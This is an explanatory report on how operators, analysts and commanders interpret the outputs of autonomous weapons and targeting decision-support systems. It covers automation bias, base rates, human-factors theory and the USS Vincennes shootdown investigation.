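# How people use autonomous weapon systems and interpret their outputs

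## The people around a weapon system and the outputs they read

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people recommendations or assessments, leaving the decision to them. A system's output is whatever it shows a person, such as a label on a radar track, a score, a list of proposed targets or a paragraph of text. Armed forces use both kinds of system, and both depend on people who can interpret their outputs. The operator works with the system's interface and reads its outputs first-hand.

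Interest in how well people interpret outputs has grown along with the use of the software. In April 2026 the US Department of Defense approved a new targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which drew on internal documents seen by Bloomberg. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described software meant to produce target options almost immediately.

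### Weapons that select and software that recommends

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) separates weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets once activated. A semi-autonomous one should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not, so if an operator sends a weapon to attack any tank of that model, the weapon is selecting the target.

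There is still no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) found none, and the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), provisionally describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. States met in Geneva in November 2026 but gave no mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

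The Harpy, an Israeli munition in service since the early 1990s, is one of the clearest examples of an autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, unless the radar stops emitting. People decided in advance that active hostile radars are military objectives, compiled the library and set the confidence required for a match. Nobody approves the particular radar, whereas with a decision-support system the software only makes a recommendation, so somebody approves the target or at least has the chance to.

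Users of decision-support systems and users of autonomous weapons face much the same problem of interpretation. The software sorts objects by features that its sensors can detect, and a person has to judge how well those features indicate a lawful target. The user of a decision-support system makes that judgement each time a recommendation appears. The user of an autonomous weapon makes most of it before launch, from test results, the stored target profile and knowledge of the area. Boulanin and colleagues point out that this user will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time of the attack that follows.

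The American Directive 3000.09 covers a function that cues targets inside a missile system but not software that recommends targets to a headquarters, because it leaves out systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that a recommendation leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the software has already structured the decision before a person enters it. The evidence on this claim about human behaviour is mixed.

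### From sensor to decision

Several people shape an output before anyone acts on it. Engineers first choose the data used to train the software to recognize, for example, a concealed military vehicle. They or the operators then set how strong a match must be to count.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways continue from that point with an invented case. Intelligence analysts, the operators in this example, ask a system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available platforms with munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the target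 is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station. The munition at hand has a larger blast radius, which changes the estimate of civilian harm. The commander who can authorise the strike and a military legal adviser weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

These people do not all see the same information. The engineer knows how the software behaved in testing but probably knows nothing about the site. The analyst can open the sources behind an entry. The commander may see only the proposed option, a score and an estimate, and the legal adviser may have to use much the same material to judge whether the strike is lawful.

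Military procedure includes checks between the steps leading to an attack. In NATO's targeting cycle, as Sari describes it, staff first vet a proposed target by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. They then decide whether the target is a lawful military objective. Immediately before the attack, the unit must positively identify the person or object in front of it as the target that staff validated.

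Vetting serves a legal duty under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one that force will hit. An output can help with all four tasks without settling any of them. Sari notes that even if everyone agrees that rocket launchers are military objectives, it may still be unclear whether the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

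### People who never see the screen

Everyone in that chain is a direct stakeholder, someone who uses the system or works with its outputs. An indirect stakeholder is someone who is affected by the system but does not use it, such as a civilian near a target or the crew of a friendly aircraft that appears as a track on another unit's display.

The distinction comes from value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onward. They objected that designers tend to study the people who use a technology directly and overlook others it affects. In one of their examples, designers had built electronic medical records around the needs of hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses, with too little thought for patients' privacy.

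Unlike patients, who can ask to see their records, the civilians in the invented case above don't know that their posts about troop movements supply data to a targeting system. If the software misclassifies a post, they cannot correct it, although they may be the only people who know what drove down their street.

A person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. A pilot may rely on one targeting display while appearing as a track on someone else's. Some direct stakeholders are not operators. A commander who hears a spoken briefing, for example, gets the system's outputs second-hand and depends on the operator to pass on any uncertainty that came with them.

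### Forms of output and typical misreadings

A track is a system's running record of one moving object, and a track label gives the object's category, such as friendly, unknown or hostile. The sensors measure position, speed and perhaps a radio reply, and the software or a crew member infers the category. The typical mistake is to read the label as an observation. If a friendly aircraft's identification transponder fails, the missing reply may lead the software or crew to mislabel its track, and the wrong label will look the same on the screen as any other.

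A confidence score is a number the system attaches to an output to say how likely it is to be right. The score is calibrated if outputs scored 80% are right 80% of the time. Some scores only measure how closely an object resembles a stored profile, and nobody may have compared them with outcomes in the field. A reader who sees "90%" beside a vehicle can easily take it as a 90% chance that a strike would be justified. The number concerns the type of vehicle. It does not cover who is inside, or whether the vehicle still has a military use. (A score that did well in tests can also mislead where real targets are rare, a problem of base rates.)

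People tend to read a high place on a ranked list as proof that a target is sound. But rank is relative, so the top entry on a list of weak candidates is still weak. The order also depends on what developers rewarded in training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system could learn to favour lower-value targets that are easy to confirm over high-value ones. A commander who read such a list as an order of military importance would misjudge the targets' relative value, even if each entry were accurate.

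The usual mistake in interpreting alerts is to assume that no alert means no threat. It can also mean that no sensor covers that direction, or that the signal fell just below the threshold.

Written summaries are the newest of these forms, and language models can now produce them inside military software. Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Readers may assume a fluent summary is complete. They cannot see whether the model left out a report or turned an analyst's "possibly" into a flat statement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs, and such errors are hard to catch by reading alone.

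Designers can accompany an output with an explanation, which is information about the data or reasoning behind it. A simple example is a target list that shows the sources for each entry. An explanation may expose a mistake, but it also gives the operator one more thing to interpret under time pressure.

### Approval before each attack and supervision with a power to stop

The consequences of a misreading depend on what the person can do. Some systems need a human to approve each attack, which specialists call having a human in the loop. Others act on their own while a human on the loop watches and can stop them. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system can work either way.

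Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these phrases to the directive's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. The phrases are not American policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appears in the directive. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

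A weapon's hardware does not determine the operator's role. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. But the operator must make the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites.

The two arrangements differ most when the operator is slow or unsure. A weapon that needs approval does not fire while the operator hesitates, whereas a supervised weapon fires unless the operator stops it. A supervisor therefore has to notice a wrong output in time to have any effect. An approver has to act before anything happens, although that act may become just a click.

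Some autonomous weapons allow neither arrangement once they are out of contact, and lawyers disagree about what their users must then do. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that machines cannot make legal determinations, so users must be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, objects that there is no particular object to classify at that point. He concludes that the machine must do part of the verification, and that this is acceptable only where the operator can anticipate how the machine will do it. On either view, the user has to interpret a forecast of the system's behaviour, since there may be no live output to read.

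### Following advice and rejecting it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation even when it is at least as reliable as the alternative.

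| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Needless rejection (as a habit: algorithm aversion) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Commission error (as a habit: automation bias) | Correct override |

Omission errors fit this table only if silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

Each cell describes a single decision, while bias and aversion are tendencies across many. An operator who always follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will make five commission errors, and nobody could have done better if the screen gave no hint of which five outputs were wrong. The errors are much stronger evidence of automation bias if contrary evidence was available and the operator did not check it. Correct reliance is ambiguous too, because someone who approves every output without reading it will be counted as relying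 correctly most of the time if the system is good.

Trust calibration, the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the situation at hand, is what matters over the long run. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes failures of calibration in both directions, as over-trust and under-trust. A person who avoids one does not necessarily fall into the other. Kahn and colleagues make this point about their two main concepts, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Strong bias rules out aversion, but a person without bias may simply be using the system as intended. This holds only for one system in one setting, since the same operator might rely too much on a radar near a cluttered coast and too little on it over open sea.

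The errors also endanger different people. A crew that follows a wrong "hostile" label may kill people in an airliner, who are indirect stakeholders, while an incoming missile may kill the crew itself if it rejects a correct label. In their draft, the UN experts ask states to prevent and mitigate automation bias but include no matching clause on aversion, which Kahn and colleagues consider potentially just as harmful.

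### Understanding an output and trusting it

Understanding an output is different from trusting it. An engineer may know exactly how a system computes a score and still disregard it because the training images came from a desert and the unit is now fighting in a forest. An operator may trust the same score after months without a visible mistake, yet have no idea what it measures. The operator's reliance could even be well calibrated as long as conditions stay the same. When they change, the score's track record is no longer a reliable guide, and someone has to know what the score is based on to notice this.

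Understanding also comes in degrees. Puscas uses a standard account of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator perceives that a track is labelled "hostile", comprehends that the label is based on the aircraft's speed and a missing radio reply, and projects where the aircraft will be in two minutes. A clear display helps with perception but may do little for comprehension. Many of the engineers whose work Puscas reviews doubt that good design can make a complex system simple, and think it only hides the complexity from the user. An operator can therefore find a display clear and report high trust in the system without being able to explain what a number on the display means.

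## Theory of when a person can catch a machine's mistake

Two very different lists of targets can both be described as "90% accurate", and the difference between them determines how many mistakes reach the reviewer. How many of those the reviewer catches depends on evidence, time and attention. Decades ago, psychologists and engineers studied how people catch mistakes in factories and cockpits, and their theories give fairly definite predictions for weapon operators.

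### Two meanings of "90% accurate"

Suppose that 10,000 people live in an area and 200 of them are fighters. A classifier, which is software that sorts cases into categories, flags 90% of the fighters and also, by mistake, 10% of the civilians. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those on review and time further down.)

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
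| **Not flagged** | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged people (15.5%) are fighters, even though the classifier sorts 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians correctly. The cause is the low base rate, the share of fighters in the population. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so the 10% of civilians it wrongly flags come to 980 people, far more than the 180 fighters it correctly flags.

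If 90% of the names on a 200-name list are right, 180 belong to fighters and 20 to civilians. To produce that list from the same population, a classifier could flag only 20 of the 9,800 civilians, or about 0.2%. It would have to be far better than a classifier that flags 10% of them, although a seller could truthfully call both 90% accurate.

If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters that the classifier flags and *f* the share of civilians it flags, then the share of flagged people who are fighters is

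*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

By the same formula, a classifier can do well in testing and still be wrong about most of the people it flags in use. If developers test the first classifier on records of which half belong to fighters, *p* is 0.5 and 90% of the flagged records are correct. In the area described above, *p* is 0.02, and the same software is right about only 15.5% of the people it flags. To recognize this drop, an operator who knows the test result also needs at least a rough idea of how many people in the area are fighters. Press reports of a 10% error rate for Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza, are also hard to interpret without knowing what the army measured the 10% as a share of.

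### What a reviewer adds

Suppose next that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer has independent evidence, such as fresh surveillance of the site, and catches half of the wrong recommendations while rejecting 10% of the good ones. A second reviewer sees only the data the machine used, and catches 10% of the wrong recommendations while rejecting 2% of the good ones.

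| | Wrong recommendations approved | Good recommendations approved | Errors among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| **Reviewer with independent evidence** | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| **Reviewer with the machine's own data** | 90 | 882 | 9.3% |

A second reviewer who checks the same data hardly changes the error rate, because both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If a fighter has given his phone to a cousin, software that relies on the phone record will mistake the cousin for the fighter, and an analyst who reads the same record probably will too. Target vetting therefore helps most when it uses information the software did not have.

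Rejecting more recommendations lowers the error rate only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong ones than of the good ones. A reviewer who rejected a tenth of them at random would leave the error rate at 10%. Review multiplies the odds that an approved recommendation is wrong by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *r*), where *c* is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches and *r* is the share of good ones the reviewer rejects. The multiplier is about 0.56 for the first reviewer and 0.92 for the second.

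Ordinary review also cannot fix a bad list. If the first reviewer checked the 1,160 names from the earlier example with the same error rates, they would approve 162 fighters and 490 civilians, so three-quarters of the approved names would still be wrong. To cut that share to 10% without rejecting more fighters, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of the civilians on the original list.

Seeing the machine's answer influences a reviewer's judgement even when the reviewer has other evidence. According to the US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), people combine a system's recommendation with their own knowledge of the situation, and a faulty decision aid can make them more likely to err. The advice can also slow them down because they have to consider it too. The report says that software works much better when it criticises a plan after a person has made it, because the person commits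 to a judgement before the machine can bias it.

Careful review also takes more time. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 recommendations take one person 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes each, they take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. Suppose 100 of the recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches a tenth of the errors at 20 seconds each and half at 30 minutes each. The quick review then finds a mistake about every 33 minutes, and the slow one finds a mistake every ten hours. A headquarters that looked only at the time spent per mistake found would prefer the quick review, and it would approve 90 wrong targets instead of 50. It could also ask the software for fewer recommendations, which is the only way to give each one more time without more staff hours.

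### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The calculations above treat the catch rate as fixed, but it changes with the design of the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied process industries, found that people have two jobs left once engineers have automated everything they know how to automate. They have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but automation makes them worse at both.

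Vigilance research has shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers add alarms for this reason, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Operators also stop watching a system closely once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes make them keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an operator who must click to approve a target could easily do so without taking in the information on the screen.

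Her more serious objection is that nobody can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak for the task, the operator has no sound standard for what is acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An analyst who receives a ranked list drawn from millions of messages is in much the same position. The analyst cannot redo the ranking and can only ask whether each entry looks plausible, so they will miss errors that do.

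Bainbridge concluded that if a person must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. That would be a major concession for armed forces that buy targeting software to get options within seconds.

Taking over is even harder, because skills fade without practice and an operator needs more skill than usual when the machine fails. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An air-defence crew with a minute to judge a radar track doesn't have that time, so the theory predicts that the crew will rely on the system's label.

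Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would not have. The same may be true of analysts who once compiled target files themselves. If so, early trials of a targeting system will overstate how well later staff can review its output.

She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training. *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, applies this to military staffing. In the worst case, anyone who has to override a machine needs all the skill and awareness required to do the task manually, so automation may reduce staffing by less than planners expect.

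Not all of this theory applies directly to weapons. The half-hour limit concerns passive watching, so it applies better to someone supervising a weapon that fires unless stopped than to an analyst who approves targets one by one. But the analyst may never learn whether a strike hit the right person, while people who run a process by hand often see the result of an action within seconds and can correct it.

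### Endsley's levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed the three levels of situation awareness introduced earlier (perception, comprehension and projection). These levels help identify the point at which an operator loses track.

At the first level, the operator doesn't notice something, such as a change in the altitude shown beside a track whose label stays the same. Teaching slides from NASA place complacency at this level. They define it as a failure to monitor an otherwise reliable system and give the example of a China Airlines crew that did not monitor engine thrust before its aircraft rolled.

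In a failure at the second level, the operator sees the right information but misunderstands it. Automation with several modes makes this more likely, and the US Air Force reports that even highly trained pilots do not fully understand all the modes of their navigation and guidance systems. A crew that believes its weapon is waiting for approval when it is in automatic mode will misread what the display shows next. In a failure at the third level, the operator cannot foresee what the system will do next. Each level depends on the one before, so a late start on the first leaves less time for the others.

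People who oversee automation are slow to detect a problem and then to work out what is happening, which is known as being out of the loop. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* attributes this to poor vigilance, changes in the feedback people receive, and the difference between processing information actively and passively. The last cause suggests that operators who work out part of the picture themselves will understand it better than those who receive it complete.

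The theory implies that the supervisor of a weapon must notice a mistake, understand it and intervene in the time available. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), lists what a supervisor needs in order to intervene: situational awareness, enough time and a mechanism such as a communication link. The first two are connected, because a supervisor who is more aware of the situation at the start takes less time to notice and understand a problem. If a weapon will fire in 30 seconds, and the operator takes 15 seconds to notice something odd and 20 to understand it, the operator will press the stop button too late even if it works perfectly.

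### Lee and See on trust

Operators cannot follow everything that complex software does, so they need another way to decide how far to rely on it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See argue that trust guides this decision. They define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something else will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, an operator may trust a system but not rely on it, for example when there is no time to set it up.

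Lee and See argue that trust rests on three kinds of information: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Weapon operators often have little information about performance. If nobody establishes who died in a strike, the system's record contains no failure, and operators have to base their trust on a briefing or on their unit's opinion of the software. Such opinions can affect how people respond to a system. In research that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms cancelled this effect.

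Trust in a system can be right on average but wrong in a particular case. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how well trust distinguishes between a system's functions. An operator whose trust lacks this specificity might see that a system finds vehicles reliably and so accept its estimate of civilian harm as well. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a system that could reliably locate and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking account of nearby civilians.

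Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows changes in performance. In experiments on process control that Lee and See review, a fault affected trust most strongly at first and the effect then faded exponentially. A first-order differential equation describes such a pattern. In its simplest form,

d*T*/d*t* = (*P* − *T*)/*τ*,

where *T* is trust, *P* is performance as the operator perceives it, and *τ* is a constant that is larger for people who adjust slowly. If *τ* is ten days and an enemy starts to jam the sensors, about half of the operator's excess trust remains after a week. (The ten days are illustrative.) That assumes the operator sees the decline. When errors stay hidden, *P* does not fall and neither does trust. A confidence score that changed with conditions could shorten the delay in principle, though only experiments can show whether people use one that way.

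The most useful part of the theory for weapons is its feedback loop. People monitor a highly trusted system less often, so they miss occasional faults and their trust keeps growing. If they distrust a system, they don't use it, so they never see it succeed and keep distrusting it. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to rarely check the equipment and another to stop using the same equipment.

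Operators who distrust a decision-support system that points out potential targets can still check its suggestions against the raw data without following them. They can observe how an autonomous weapon performs only by letting it act. Distrust of the weapon is therefore likely to last longer, unless exercises or simulators give crews a safe way to watch it work.

### Reliable systems and rare errors

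All three theories imply that a system's remaining errors can become harder to catch as it gets more reliable. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) calls this the automation conundrum, in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as the system becomes more autonomous and reliable. A slide from a 2021 event at the US National Academies describes a similar trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and has worse consequences when it fails.

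Part of the reason is that a reviewer of an accurate system can go for hours without seeing an error. At 20 seconds per recommendation, a system that is wrong one time in ten makes an error about every three minutes, while one that is wrong one time in a thousand makes one about every 5.6 hours. By then, the reviewer has spent most of a shift on recommendations that were all correct. The rare errors may also be harder to notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

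Making a system more accurate can let more mistakes through if the reviewer becomes less attentive, but this is mainly a danger when the improvement is small. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations in a thousand and the reviewer catches half of them, so 50 get through. If an improvement cuts the wrong recommendations to 60 but the reviewer then catches only 10% of them, 54 get through. If it cuts them to 10, no more than 10 can get through, even if the reviewer stops checking altogether. Which case is typical depends on how steeply attention falls, which the theories don't quantify.

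Civilian experiments reviewed by Lee and See suggest that a machine's reliability only partly explains why people miss its failures. People who had other tasks besides monitoring a highly reliable system were poor at detecting its failures, even when they were experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent. People whose only task was to monitor detected almost all the failures, which is better than one would expect from Bainbridge's account. But an intelligence cell in a busy campaign is more like the group with other tasks. In another of these studies, people were substantially better at detecting failures after doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes.

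Low monitoring may even be rational. Lee and See cite the psychologist Neville Moray's view that operators sensibly balance the effort of checking against the probability of a failure. A check is worth making if *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *k* the effort of checking. As the system improves, *p* falls and fewer checks are worthwhile. But in targeting, the unit bears *k* while much of *L* falls on indirect stakeholders such as the target's neighbours, so a level of checking that suits the unit may be much too low for them.

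### Questions that theory leaves open

Designers cannot use any of these theories to work out how often operators will err. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that performance can be predicted from the level of automation, quote a 1985 warning about methods for dividing work between people and machines. Those methods assumed that engineers had large amounts of data on human performance which they could calibrate to the conditions of a new design, but no such data existed. A designer can expect a bored crew to miss errors, but cannot tell from theory whether it will miss one in ten or nine in ten.

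In the abstract of *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds new difficulties, including that its limits are opaque to its users.

Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration presupposes someone who can judge which outputs are correct. They accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to its use where goals and possible outcomes are uncertain. Whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher is a well-defined question, and investigators can sometimes settle it afterwards. But researchers have no reference answer for whether destroying the launcher justified the expected harm to civilians, so they cannot score an operator's reliance on a system's assessment of that question.

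The same theories also leave open which way a person will err, because they predict both automation bias (relying on a machine too much) and algorithm aversion (relying on it too little). Lee and See report that people with high confidence in their own ability and low trust in a system tend to work manually, while people with low self-confidence tend to rely on the machine. A veteran officer might reject good advice that a new analyst with a long queue would accept without reading. People who expect perfection may stop using a system after they first see it fail. Some studies find that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, and Lee and See conclude that no single threshold exists.

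## Accident investigations of the USS Vincennes and the Patriot missile system

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery. Official inquiries into these cases describe in detail how crews misread their systems' outputs.

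### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays so a crew can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner's flight second by second, along with most of the buttons operators pressed.

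The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines, 27 minutes late on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield, and the Vincennes had received warnings of possible attacks over the 4 July weekend. The ship was already in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Three minutes into the flight, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and equipment off desks in the combat information centre, where the crew worked.

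The table compares the tapes with what the crew said and did. Distances are in nautical miles and times in GMT.

| Time | What the tapes recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| **06:47** | New track at 47 miles and 900 feet, over the runway | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| **06:50** | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
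| **06:51** | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 and plans to fire at 20 miles |
| **06:52** | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| **06:53** | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, and still climbing | A crew member begins to report a descent |
| **06:54:05** | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| **06:54:43** | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

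The sequence took about seven minutes. The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats.

### How the crew came to see an F-14

Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 sent only code 6760 in Mode III, a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use. The Vincennes crew thought it had also sent code 1100 in Mode II, which they associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send Mode II.

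The second code appeared on a device that showed raw replies from the area its operator had aimed it at. The identification supervisor selected the airliner while it was over the runway. The listening area did not follow a selected aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand, so for almost 90 seconds the device kept collecting replies from Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. Radio signals traveled unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, and that the supervisor wrongly associated the code with the airliner. Aegis's main computers, which attach each reply to a particular track, never held a Mode II code for Flight 655.

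The supervisor announced his reading over the ship's internal voice network. Several people believed that the ship's intelligence room had also reported an F-14, although the operator there denied it. Two others remembered seeing the Mode II code on their own consoles, but the tapes contradict them. A single ambiguous reading therefore seemed to come from several independent sources. Another operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen.

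One officer objected, jumping up and calling out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The supervisor had checked an airline timetable when the track first appeared, but the flight was running late.

The airliner's track number also changed during these minutes. The Vincennes first reported the aircraft to other ships as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. The Vincennes's computers matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who called up 4474 after that would have seen the wrong aircraft's data, and one operator selected that number for five seconds.

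There is little evidence that this explains why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and concluded that the crew had not mixed up tracks. The distant aircraft was also above 11,000 feet, too high to account for the 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered. However, the tapes did not record what the captain and his two senior advisers selected on their displays, so they cannot show whether one of them looked up the old number.

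### The reports of a descent

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly throughout. But the large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude in real time. It appeared as a number on a smaller readout at each console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one.

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, used every gap on the voice network to update the captain's team, and by the end he was yelling. He reported that the aircraft was descending. The investigators estimated that the first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The captain's main adviser on air warfare passed the reports on without checking them, although the console in front of him showed the aircraft climbing. He told the inquiry that he had "no reason to doubt" the people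 who made them.

Fogarty suggested two ways the coordinator could have gone wrong. He may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. Or he may have confused distance and altitude on his readout. The memory of 7,800 feet probably dated from after the shot, since the aircraft fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

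Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed sharply, Fogarty sought advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. From their analysis, he concluded that once the coordinator was convinced he was watching an F-14, he unconsciously distorted information to fit the scenario he expected. The US Department of Defense report calls this "scenario fulfillment". The explanation fits the order of events, because the false altitude reports came after the crew had settled on an F-14. But the advisers already knew the outcome of the mistake they were explaining, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". The tapes would show the same thing if the coordinator had simply confused two numbers.

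Automation bias describes only the start of this accident, when the supervisor read too much into a signal. Later, the crew mistakenly relied on what colleagues said while the correct altitude was on a screen. Algorithm aversion does not describe this mistake either, because nobody looked at the altitude Aegis displayed and rejected it.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so the common, stronger claim that it correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it is wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. Its radar operators could not even judge the size of a contact.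 The first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", followed a standing order that covered every track starting in Iran, and the second, "F-14", came from the crew.

Aegis held data from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner. The aircraft was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending only a Mode III code. But this did not prove it was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same corridors and sent Mode III codes too.

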